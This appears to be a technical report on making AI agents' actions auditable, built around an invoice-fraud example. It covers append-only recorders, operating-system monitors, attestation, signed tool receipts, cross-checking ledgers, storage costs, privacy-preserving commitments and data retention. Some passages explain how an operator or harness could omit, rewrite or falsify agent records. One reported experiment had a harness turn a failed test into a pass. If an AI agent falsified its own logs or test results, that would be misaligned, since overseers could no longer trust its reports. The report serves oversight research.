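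An intruder who takes over the harness at 9:00 could do the same from then on. Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 scheme was designed to protect only entries written before a break-in, and the Agent Flight Recorder has the same limit. Many agents lack even that protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most of them keep a simple JSON log, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

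Reading a record carefully is a less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues gave AI models and people 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one at a time. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

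The operator could also lose the text behind a hash. If its archive loses the supplier's web page, the log still proves that the agent received some text with the hash 19fa, but nobody can read that text. The supplier may have a copy of its email but not of the page as the thief altered it. A blockchain anchor doesn't help, because it stores only hashes. The customer could require the operator to deposit the text with an outside custodian before each payment, but the customer would then depend on the custodian to keep and release it.

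### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can falsify it, so the first remedy is to give that job to another program. Zhang's system from *Right to History*, called PunkGo, runs on the user's machine and is the only program that may add entries. The agent submits each action, which can be to observe, create, change or execute something. PunkGo then goes through seven steps:

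1. It checks whether the agent may perform this action on this target.
2. It calculates a cost for the action.
3. It sets that amount aside from the agent's budget.
4. It checks that the submission has the right form.
5. It charges the budget.
6. It adds an entry to the Merkle tree.
7. It returns a receipt.

The budget stops an agent from flooding the system. For risky actions, PunkGo can wait for a person's approval and log both the request and the answer.

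Zhang offers proof sketches, which no computer has checked, for five guarantees: the log only grows, every permitted action within budget gets an entry, the top hash matches the contents, agents stay within their permissions, and no budget falls below zero. All five held in the tests. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo recorded the 15 that were allowed and rejected the other five.

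On a desktop computer, the system handled about 400 actions per second. Producing an inclusion proof was slower and took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, because the software loads every hash first. This made a test with 100,000 entries impractical, although better software could avoid the problem.

Two of PunkGo's design choices limit what an investigator would learn from the log. Rejected actions leave no entry, so the log wouldn't show that a hijacked agent had tried several forbidden payments before it found a permitted one. The agent also carries out commands itself and reports the results, and PunkGo checks only the form of the report, so the log records what agents claim to have done, as Zhang acknowledges. The completeness guarantee covers only what an agent submits, so an agent that can reach the web directly could read the thief's page without submitting anything.

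Other systems monitor the agent from the operating system, so the agent doesn't have to report anything. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs in the core of an operating system. *AgentLoupe* copies the harness's requests to the model just before encryption and the answers just after decryption. It also records when the agent opens files, starts programs and makes network connections. In the invoice case, it could capture the saved note inside the payment request even if the harness left the note out of its own log. But it caps each piece of traffic at about 128 kilobytes, so a long context might not fit. These systems still rely on the honesty of whoever administers the machine, usually the operator.

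### Counters and attested recorders

Both PunkGo and the Agent Flight Recorder number their events. If the log jumps from 5 to 7, somebody has removed number 6. But the recorder assigns the numbers, so an event it never records leaves no gap.

Counters would work better if the sources assigned the numbers. Suppose the mail server numbered each message it delivered to the agent during a run. If the operator handed over only messages 1 and 3, the customer would know to ask for message 2. A missing final message would leave no gap, so the server would also need to provide the total. The customer would still have to trust the server to number every message. Numbering wouldn't help with the saved note, because the operator runs the memory store and could renumber its contents.

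Remote attestation guards against an operator running a doctored recorder. The recorder runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's administrator should be unable to alter. The processor hashes the code as it loads, then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the hash. The customer compares this hash with that of the published recorder. A match is evidence that the operator started the right program.

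According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the protected environment, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the manufacturer's attestation system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof that a program is running as expected. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) says attestation has traditionally covered the state of the platform, and proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its job.

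Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the program through which all tool calls pass, but leave this as future work. Attestation would make it much harder for the operator to quietly delete the line of code that logs saved notes. It would still depend on the assumptions that no input reaches the agent by another route and that the approved code is correct. Attestation alone would not have exposed the Copilot gap, because the flaw was in Microsoft's genuine software, and a valid report would have confirmed that the flawed version was running.

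### Receipts from tools and data sources

The service that receives a tool call can also keep a record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the time, the type of action, the result status and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a witnessed log. The operator can't forge a receipt without the service's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking it took 0.28, excluding network time.

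This differs from a receipt that the agent's own software signs, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), where the software that runs the tools holds a secret key that the model can't see. Such receipts can expose a model that invents a tool call, but they don't protect a customer from the operator, which controls the software and the key.

For the invoice, the mail server could issue a receipt for the email, and the supplier's website could issue one for the page. Each receipt would prove what the service sent, but not what the harness passed to the model. The saved note would have no independent receipt, because no outside service supplied it. The customer would also have to trust that the services weren't colluding with the operator.

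Figuera acknowledges that an agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A log might also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. The owner can make this harder by downloading the whole log or using several logs. The largest obstacle is that no services had adopted the protocol when the paper was written, and Figuera sees no reason for them to do so without regulation or commercial pressure.

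### Matching two records

Many servers already keep logs for their own purposes, and an investigator can compare these with the operator's. Zhao and colleagues give a constructed example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Such a mismatch shows the investigator where to look, and a gateway log that records which program sent each email could settle the question. The comparison relies on the gateway's log being accurate and complete, and it can't reveal emails that bypassed the gateway.

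Dai and colleagues tested this approach on coding agents. They kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs and file changes on the machine. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything only in the record had been invented or rewritten.

The researchers fixed the rules for their strictest test before they produced any records. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and its check for invented text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs because it didn't save the replies it rejected or the rejections themselves. Each task took at most seven minutes, so the method still needs a test on agents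 that run for days.

A harness can also falsify data before it reaches the model, so that the log records the false version. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The record of the model's traffic also showed a pass, but the machine's own record of the test program revealed the change in all 11 cases. If the purchasing agent's harness had changed the account number in the supplier's email, the traffic with the model would show the false number, and the investigator would need the mail server's copy to discover the change.

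A ledger that the operator controls gives the customer little protection from the operator. But unless the operator runs the model itself, the model provider also receives every request and may keep a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. The provider's copy of Monday's payment request would include the saved note even if the operator had left it out of the log, because the harness had to send the note for the model to read it. The customer would still depend on the provider to keep that copy and hand it over.

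## How much storage would it take, and what would it cost?

A model provider that keeps every request, or an operator that saves the full context at every step, stores the same text many times, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The log contains only hashes and short labels, so the separate content store can take up 16 to about 1,600 times as much space as the log, depending on how the harness saves the content.

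### One long session, saved three ways

An agent might take 200 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to its context. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a short word or part of a longer one. At about 4 bytes per token, each step adds about 8,000 bytes.

- If the harness saves the whole context every time, it stores 8,000 bytes at step 1, 16,000 at step 2 and 1.6 million at step 200. The total is 8,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 8,000 × 20,100, or about 161 MB.
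- If it saves only what each step added, it stores 200 × 8,000 bytes, or 1.6 MB. An investigator can still rebuild the context at step 150 by joining the first 150 additions in order. If the harness compacts the conversation along the way, it has to save the summary as well.
- If it saves only log records of 512 bytes, the size that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder, it stores about 0.1 MB.

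The last figure depends on how the entries list their items. The example entry for Monday's payment listed everything in the context. By step 200, such a list would have about 400 items (a tool call and a result for each step), and the hashes alone would total 1.3 MB over the session, nearly as much as the content. Each entry should therefore list only the new items and point to the previous entry for the rest, with a fresh list after each compaction.

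The assumed 2,000 tokens per step is close to what real coding agents add. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. When the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. But 200 steps is a long session. The average was about 84, and the median session had only 15 steps that followed a tool result.

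The models in those sessions took in 54.9 billion tokens, or about 51 MB per session at 4 bytes per token. Only 430 million of these were new messages and tool results. The models' own output came to another 187 million, so together they added about 0.6 MB per session, not counting what the harness loaded at the start. Most of the remaining input was repeated text. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching makes repeated text cheaper to process but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

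Many other uses of AI involve much less text. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports an average of just over 5,400 tokens per request in late 2025, including the answer. The average step in the coding sessions had about 154,000 tokens of input.

### A million sessions a day

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates equal to about $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month for standard storage in one region and $0.0012 for archive storage. The table shows what an operator would pay at these rates if it ran a million of the 200-step sessions every day and kept everything for a year.

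| What the operator saves | One session | One day | Monthly bill for a year's data, standard | Same data, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context at every step | 161 MB | 161 TB | $1.1 million | $66,000 |
| Additions only | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB | $10,900 | $650 |
| Log records only | 0.1 MB | 0.1 TB | $700 | $42 |

Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep the text, because even $1.1 million a month is small compared with what these agents cost to run. Zhu and colleagues estimate that their average session would cost $9.70 at the models' list prices. Storing every full context from that session for a year would cost about one cent, and storing just the additions about a hundredth of a cent. If Monday's payment involved 100 KB of text, the operator could keep that text for ten years for about two hundredths of a cent.

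Writing many small files can cost more than storing them. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per thousand writes in standard storage. If the operator wrote each of its 200 million daily records as a separate file, it would pay $1,000 a day in write charges, far more than it pays for storage. With 256 records to a file, the charge falls to about $4. Small files can also increase the storage bill. Amazon S3's infrequent-access classes bill each file as at least 128 KB, so an 8 KB addition stored there on its own would be billed at 16 times its actual size.

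### Screenshots, long files and parallel agents

Screenshots increase these figures more than anything else. If an agent receives a 500 KB screenshot at each of its 200 steps, the additions grow from 1.6 MB to about 102 MB. A million such sessions a day would cost nearly $700,000 a month in standard storage once a year's worth had built up. If every screenshot stayed in the context and the harness saved the whole context at each step, one session would take 10 GB. Compression helps little because image files are already compressed. An operator could shrink the images further by discarding detail, but they would no longer match their hashes.

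For a long document, storing the file that the harness downloads can take far more space than storing the text that the model receives. Few models accept more than a million tokens at once, which is only about 4 MB of text. But the harness might download a 50 MB report and pass on just the first 20,000 characters, in which case the report would take up about 2,500 times as much space as the text the model received.

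Parallel agents mostly multiply the totals. Fifty sub-agents that each take 200 steps produce 10,000 log records (5 MB) and 80 MB of additions. If each also starts with a copy of the main agent's 100,000-token context, the copies add 20 MB, nearly all of it duplicated.

### Keeping identical items once

Content-addressed storage avoids such duplicates by naming each item after its hash, as in the operator's archive for Monday's payment. Before saving an item, the harness looks for a file with that name. If it finds one, it records the hash without saving the item again. Fifty sub-agents that inherit the same context would then need only one 0.4 MB copy.

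Without such a method, agent software can leave a lot of data on disk. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured eight frameworks for building agents. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, and the framework LangGraph left 323 MB on disk. In the three frameworks that saved the full history at every step, doubling the number of rounds multiplied storage by 3.3 to 3.9. They also measured a working system that prepares price quotes. Its median task left 715 KB, but one left 131 MB, compared with 2.6 MB of finished documents.

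They then moved repeated text into a compressed, content-addressed store. This shrank the frameworks' data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed the restoration tests. Six of the frameworks had saved enough data to rebuild the conversation behind all 194 recorded model calls, although the researchers used a separate recording to tell where each call began and ended. Three of the six kept the standing instructions in program code, so the saved data didn't include them. An operator relying on such a framework's own files would have to save the instructions separately.

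Ordinary compression can save more space than content addressing. Yu and colleagues reduced LangGraph's average storage from 5.1 MB per task to 0.5 MB with content addressing, and to about 0.04 MB by compressing everything together. Content addressing recognises only exact copies, whereas a compressor can also exploit the similarity between two versions of a page. However, a reader has to unpack the whole compressed archive to get one email. When the researchers looked for duplicates in LangGraph's raw database files, they found almost none, because the database had split the text across database pages. The harness should therefore identify duplicates before it writes to a database.

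Encryption can undo all of these savings. If the operator encrypts the same web page with two different keys, the results are unrelated files, and the storage system can't detect that they contain the same page. A salt, a random value mixed into the data before hashing, has a similar effect because it gives identical items different names. Yu and colleagues still recommend separate stores for separate customers, and salts where even the fact that two items match is sensitive.

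The storage cost depends on how finely the operator divides the encryption keys. If 80 KB of tool definitions and instructions is the same in all of a day's million sessions, one shared copy takes 80 KB. Storing a separately encrypted copy for each session takes 80 GB a day, which is still affordable at about $1.50 a month for each day's data. But if the harness encrypts the whole context afresh for each log entry, it has no duplicates to remove, and a session takes 161 MB again. The harness can avoid this by encrypting each item once and letting many entries refer to it.

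### Moving old content to cheaper storage

Most disputes probably surface within weeks, so an operator could keep recent content in standard storage and archive the rest. At a million sessions a day, keeping 30 days of additions in standard storage and 11 months in the archive class would cost about $1,500 a month instead of $10,900.

The files have to be large to keep the cost of moving them low. Google Cloud charges $0.05 per thousand files moved into its archive class. If each session were one file, the moves would cost $50 a day, which would double the monthly bill. If each addition were its own file, they would cost $10,000 a day. Putting thousands of sessions in each file makes the charge negligible, but it also makes it harder to remove one person's email later. The archive class also charges for at least 365 days of storage, so deleting a file early saves nothing.

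### What large transparency logs have cost

Certificate Transparency shows what it costs to run the log itself. Aas reports that Let's Encrypt split its older logs into separate databases, called shards, that each covered six months of certificates. Each shard grew to 7 to 10 TB, and the annual cloud bill approached seven figures. The main cause was the relational database that held the entries. It needed large machines with fast disks and plenty of memory, and people could overload it by trying to download the whole log. One test log failed when it reached MySQL's limit of 16 TiB.

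MerkleMap, a certificate search service that opposes the newer design, argues in *Static Certificate Transparency* that the old one didn't have to be so expensive. It calculates that 20 TB of database storage on Amazon's cloud costs $27,600 a year, and thinks $100,000 to $200,000 should cover the whole database setup. The calculation omits some of what Let's Encrypt was paying for, such as a second copy of the data in a cache. But both sides' figures imply that disk space was a small part of the bill and most of the money went on answering requests.

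The newer design saves money by answering requests with ready-made files called tiles. Each tile contains 256 log entries or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. A client that needs an inclusion proof downloads the tiles containing the relevant hashes and assembles the proof itself, whereas the old design had the server look up the hashes and assemble a proof for each request. transparency.dev's *I Built a New Certificate Transparency Log in 2024* explains that this moves resource-intensive work from the server to the client.

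Each hash tile spans eight levels of the tree, so a proof from a log of a billion entries needs four tiles of at most 8 KB each, compared with 960 bytes for a bare proof. But a full tile never changes, so ordinary web caches can store it and serve the same file to everyone. The operator can serve tiles without a database and can compress the tiles that contain entries.

Valsorda's *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (2025) puts the cost of one such log at £7,760 ($10,350) a year, of which £6,000 is hosting and support and the rest is a yearly share of a £5,250 server. In April 2026, the log was using two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and 260 GiB of disk (Valsorda, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*, 2026). McPherrin expects Let's Encrypt's tiled logs to cost perhaps more than $10,000, but far less than the old ones.

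An agent log could be much busier. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda reports that the largest six-month shard had 1.93 billion entries by June 2026. At 200 million records a day, the agents would pass that in ten days. They would average 2,300 records per second. In a test by IPng Networks, summarised by daily.dev, the same log software handled 4,400 to 5,000 certificates per second, so one log could handle the average load but might not keep up during a busy hour. The operator could instead combine each second's records into a separate small Merkle tree and submit only the top hash, which would reduce the load to 86,400 entries a day.

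A log also needs more careful storage than an ordinary database. Valsorda warns that backups are useless for a certificate log, because restoring yesterday's copy would drop entries that the operator has already promised to include. If an agent log were restored this way, a customer with a newer checkpoint would see it as evidence of tampering. The operator therefore needs several live copies of the newest entries instead of a nightly backup.

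### Blockchain fees

Publishing hashes on a blockchain adds a fee for each transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events this way would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, or $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. Both figures assume one transaction per 100 events, or 1,000 in all. On a test network, each transaction used an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work on which Ethereum bases its fees. The estimates assume a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency, and use a fee per unit of gas of 30 billionths of an ether on the main network and 0.01 billionths on the layer-2 network.

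At those rates, the million daily sessions would cost about $4,600 a day on layer 2 and nearly $14 million a day on the main network. But the fee depends on the number of anchors, not the number of events, so one anchor per minute for all the sessions together would cost about $3.30 a day on layer 2 or $9,900 a day on the main network. These are rough figures because the price of ether and the gas fee fluctuate.

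### Searching, guarding and reading the records

An operator with a year of additions in the archive class and no index has to read all 584 TB to find every run that read the thief's page. Google Cloud charges about $27,000 to retrieve that much data, and sending a full copy to an outside auditor over the internet would add roughly $48,000. An index of web addresses, times and hashes in standard storage would let the operator retrieve only the relevant files.

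Encryption keys take almost no space. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event from one master secret, so the operator doesn't have to store 200 million new keys a day. The operator still has to pay people to control access to the master secret and keep it safe, because losing it would make the whole archive unreadable.

Storage for a legal hold, which forbids the operator to delete material that may be needed in a court case, is also cheap. Three years of additions in the archive class would cost about $2,000 a month. It is harder to work out what the hold covers. If the furniture maker's run is under the hold and shares one copy of a web page with 500 other runs, the operator can't delete the page when those runs expire. It has to track every run that refers to each item, which is why Yu and colleagues recommend counting references before deletion. They, too, think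 the obligations attached to stored data matter more than the price of disks.

Reading the content costs far more than storing it. The 200-step session contains roughly 300,000 words, which would take a person about 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An AI model could read it for about $2, at the price of $5 per million tokens that Zhu and colleagues list for several leading models in mid-2026. Reading a million sessions a day would cost about $2 million a day. The reviewing model would also be exposed to the same prompt injections as the agent. An operator would more likely review only selected sessions, such as those in which an agent paid a new account.

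## Can the record be checked without exposing private data?

An archive of everything an agent read is useful to investigators, but also to anyone who breaks into it or can demand it in court. Its record of Monday's payment would include the name and phone number of a clerk at the timber supplier, the supplier's bank details and the furniture maker's purchase prices. The clerk never used the agent and probably doesn't know it exists. Other agents' archives would contain medical letters, contracts, source code and whole copyrighted articles.

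Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and tool calls may contain passwords and access keys, and that tool results may include personal data from a company's databases. A model's reasoning can also contain guesses about someone's health or politics that nobody typed in. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that public incident reports leave out some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history, because it may be sensitive. They want developers to keep this evidence and give it to investigators on request.

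Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a company just to make it reveal its secrets in a mandatory incident report. They therefore separate what a company should log from what it should disclose. A transparency log can support this separation only if its hashes don't reveal the content.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

Although nobody can reverse SHA-256, anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare the results with a hash in the log. Suppose the log contains the hash of a nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number. There are a billion possible values, so a machine that tests a billion hashes a second would find the number within one second.

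Longer texts are harder to guess unless they are mostly predictable. A clinic might send every patient the same letter apart from the name, the date and the result. Someone who knows the wording, the patient and the date needs only two guesses to learn whether the test was positive. Public documents require no guessing, because anyone can hash a leaflet about a disease and look for the same hash in the log.

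Inclusion proofs also reveal hashes of other entries to whoever receives them. To prove that the supplier's email was entry 4 in the eight-entry log, the operator had to send the supplier the hash of entry 3, which was the customer's request. The supplier could hash guesses such as "Settle this week's invoices" and check whether any matched.

The remedy is to hash each item together with a secret random salt:

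- commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ item)

A salt of 16 random bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To test a single nine-digit number, an attacker would have to try it with every possible salt, which would take about 10²² years at a billion hashes a second. Every item needs its own salt, because identical items with the same salt would produce identical hashes. The salt also has to stay secret, because if the operator published it next to the hash, an attacker could again test all billion numbers in a second.

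To prove what the email said, the operator gives the supplier the text and the salt. The supplier hashes them together and compares the result with the hash in the log, so the operator can't substitute another email.

But salts let the operator block a check. The supplier could check its own copy of the email against a bare hash without help, but it needs the operator to provide the salt for a salted one, and an operator that expects to lose the dispute can claim to have lost the salt. An outside custodian could hold the salts as well as the texts, or the contract could count a missing salt against the operator.

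### A separate key for each event

The texts themselves stay off the log, in the operator's encrypted archive. If one key opened the whole archive, an auditor who needed three events would get access to all of them. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by giving each event its own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function that produces new keys from an old one and that nobody can feasibly reverse:

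- batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)
- event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

For an audit of Monday's payment, the operator gives the auditor the key for that event. The auditor decrypts the content, hashes it and checks that the hash matches the log. The auditor can't use the event key to decrypt any other event, because the batch key can't be derived from it.

The protection disappears if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, which opens all the events in the batch (100 in the researchers' main tests), or the master secret, which opens everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme limits disclosure only when the audit is cooperative. A court could choose to order only three event keys, but the cryptography doesn't prevent it from ordering more.

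Two other features would need changing for a context record. Each key decrypts a whole event, so a supplier checking its own email would also see the customer's request and the operator's instructions. Giving each item its own key would solve this. The recorder also hashes the unencrypted content, apparently without a salt, so despite the encryption, someone with the log record could guess the content of a predictable event and check the guess against the hash.

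### Showing one item and hiding the rest

An operator can black out parts of an entry without invalidating its proof if the entry is built for this from the start. The harness makes a salted commitment to each item and each field, then hashes the list of commitments to produce the entry's leaf in the Merkle tree. The supplier would receive something like this:

```
ENTRY 6: COPY FOR THE SUPPLIER
context: 9 items
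 1     gap (added by the model provider)
 2-6   hidden                  commitments only
 7     supplier's email        text and salt
 8     hidden                  commitment only
 9     supplier's web page     text and salt
other fields: hidden           commitments only
```

The supplier computes the commitments for items 7 and 9, puts them in the list with the others, and hashes the list. An ordinary inclusion proof then links that hash to a checkpoint. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, also uses salted hashes to disclose some fields and hide others, so a shop can check a customer's age without learning their address.

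The supplier can see that the operator has hidden six items, but not whether the note about not telephoning is one of them. Selective disclosure therefore lets the operator show only the evidence that helps its case. If the dispute depends on a hidden item, a court or an agreed expert has to look at it.

The operator shouldn't keep passwords at all. Birkholz and colleagues recommend configurable rules for removing common patterns from records, but a hash of the edited text wouldn't match a hash of what the model received. The harness could instead split an email around the password, commit to each piece separately, and then delete the password and its salt. The rest of the email could still be checked.

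The entries don't have to be public either. The operator can show them only to the parties to a dispute and publish just the checkpoints, which witnesses can still countersign. But outsiders can't monitor such a log for suspicious entries, so the customer would have to do that or hire someone with access.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For instance, the operator could prove that the account number in the payment request matched the one in the supplier's email, while keeping the number and the rest of the email secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest such proofs as a way to satisfy an auditor who could otherwise compel full disclosure, but leave them to future work.

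These proofs are practical for short, precisely defined checks. Long texts take a lot of computation because the proof has to reproduce the hash calculation step by step. A typical version of SHA-256 for this purpose needs 25,000 to 30,000 arithmetic constraints per 64 bytes, so a 400 KB context would need more than 150 million. Newer hash functions take much less computation to prove, but the log would have to use one from the start.

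Proving that a particular model produced the payment request from the logged context is much harder. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and an agent may call a much larger model hundreds of times. A proof also can't answer a question that has no exact definition, such as whether any of the emails tried to manipulate the agent.

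### What timing, volume and tool names reveal

Even if every text stays secret, the rest of the record can reveal a lot. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves tool names and times unencrypted. A competitor with access to those records could see that the furniture maker pays its suppliers on Monday mornings. If a law firm's agent suddenly made thousands of calls to a company-accounts database over a weekend, a reader might guess that a client was planning a takeover.

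Birkholz and colleagues list many more such clues. An attacker can use software versions to work out which known flaws to try, folder and project names reveal what a company is working on, and token counts may hint at what a conversation was about. Session numbers can link one person's activity over months. In their format, the session number, the agent's vendor and the times remain readable even when the operator encrypts everything else. Two people who receive the same record can also discover this by comparing signatures.

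Certificate Transparency has already caused leaks like this. A company that gets a certificate for "new-product.example.com" reveals that name to anyone who reads the logs. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Quirin Scheitle and colleagues put certificates for unannounced names into the logs as bait, and scanners began to probe the names within minutes. The IETF considered letting certificate authorities hide part of a name, but this never became a standard. Companies can instead get a certificate for "*.example.com", which covers all such names without listing them.

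When a developer signs a release with Sigstore after logging in with an email address, the short-lived certificate includes that address, and Sigstore's public log keeps it permanently. The signing tool warns users of this, but a developer who signs from a private account by mistake can't remove the entry. A public agent log that named the employee behind each request would also expose those names permanently, and the employees would have seen no warning.

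An operator can hide most of this information by recording cryptographic commitments to tool names instead of the names themselves, using new session numbers for each outside reader, publishing checkpoints at fixed times, and adding dummy entries to disguise busy periods. Outsiders could then no longer search by tool name, so the operator would have to run the searches for them or give an investigator a private index.

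### Can anyone delete from a log that never forgets?

The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions such as data the company needs for a legal claim. The operator could therefore keep the clerk's email while the dispute over the €48,200 lasted, but it would struggle to justify keeping every email forever in case one mattered. If it removed an entry from the log, however, the log's consistency proofs would fail, just as they would after tampering.

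The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, which raise the same problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, published it as *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, although the EDPB says the safeguards could still be useful there. A witnessed log that one company runs for others to check falls somewhere between such a chain and the ones the guidelines fully cover.

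The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse, so a company can't keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists just because deletion is hard. If it didn't plan for deletion, it may have to delete the whole chain. Encrypted and hashed personal data is still personal data, and unsalted hashes generally don't protect it well enough on a public chain. The EDPB prefers that companies keep the data elsewhere and put only a proof of its existence on the chain, such as a commitment or a hash made with a secret key. But later in the same guidance, it advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. A cautious operator could avoid the question by keeping even the salted hashes in a private log and publishing only checkpoints.

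Does destroying a salt count as erasure? It can, on the EDPB's account, if nobody can then use reasonably likely means to connect what remains with a person. The operator would have to delete the email as well as the salt, and several things could still go wrong:

- The supplier, an auditor or a backup may have a copy of the salt. Once the operator has disclosed a salt to prove something, it can't be sure of getting it back.
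- The entry may still identify the clerk. "Mail server, message 88213" leads straight to the clerk if the mail server keeps its own records, so the operator should commit to that field too.
- The hash function may turn out to be weaker than people thought.

Destroying an encryption key has similar limits. The EDPB warns that advances in code-breaking will eventually expose encrypted text stored on the chain. Text in a separate archive is safer because the operator can delete it along with the key.

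Derived keys also make erasure harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The master secret can likewise recreate a deleted batch key. An operator that expects erasure requests would do better to generate an independent random key for each item. At 200 million 32-byte keys a day, a year's keys would take up 2.3 TB and cost about $44 a month in standard storage, though keys need better protection than ordinary files. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say that depends on the jurisdiction, the metadata and how long the operator keeps records.

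The EDPB is most confident about perfectly hiding commitments, which reveal nothing about the content however much computing power an attacker has. Once the operator deletes the original data and the secret value, the commitment is useless to everyone. The best-known such scheme, the Pedersen commitment, often relies on elliptic curves to stop the operator from later claiming it committed to different data. If outsiders have read the NSA's December advice correctly, an operator might be able to open a commitment that relies on these curves to a different email. A salted SHA-256 hash isn't perfectly hiding, but it doesn't depend on elliptic curves.

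Whether a commitment is personal data may also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The consultation on the draft ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An independent witness that has only a top hash, and no realistic way to get the salts, would have a good case that it holds no personal data. A log company that stores entries on the operator's instructions would not have a good case, because the EDPB judges such a company by what its client can identify. A contract that forbids the log company to seek the salts would not be enough by itself to change this, and a legal right to obtain them would weaken the company's case.

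Successful erasure also destroys evidence. The entry keeps its place in the tree and other entries still verify, but nobody can show what the email said. A dishonest operator could delete an embarrassing instruction and claim that privacy law required it. Operators should therefore log every deletion with its date and reason, and keep the salts and texts for any run in dispute. Birkholz and colleagues also want a log of who looked at which records and on what legal basis, and they note that this log will also contain personal data.

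### Model providers that keep nothing

The model provider's copy of a request can expose an item that the operator left out of its log, but only while the provider still has that copy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *API and data retention* set out the main terms for its business customers:

| Service or situation | What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
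|---|---|---|
| Standard access through the API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, with exceptions | Not stored after the response |
| Its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises otherwise |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
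| Content that its safety systems flag | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

Even the standard retention period could be too short for the invoice case. Three weeks before the payment, the agent saved the note about not telephoning. On the day of the payment, the customer would have at most nine days left to request the provider's copy of the run in which the agent wrote that note. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider would have no copy, although Anthropic still keeps the results of its automatic safety checks.

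Providers and some of their customers disagree about how much data providers need to keep. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, and gives safety work as the reason. Less than three months after those models launched, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company had dropped the requirement under pressure from business customers. Yet Anthropic's terms, which are recent enough to cover Fable 5.2, still list the requirement for both models unless the company expressly authorises an exception. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic now grants exceptions more readily. CX Today also reported that, the month before, OpenAI had announced a system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

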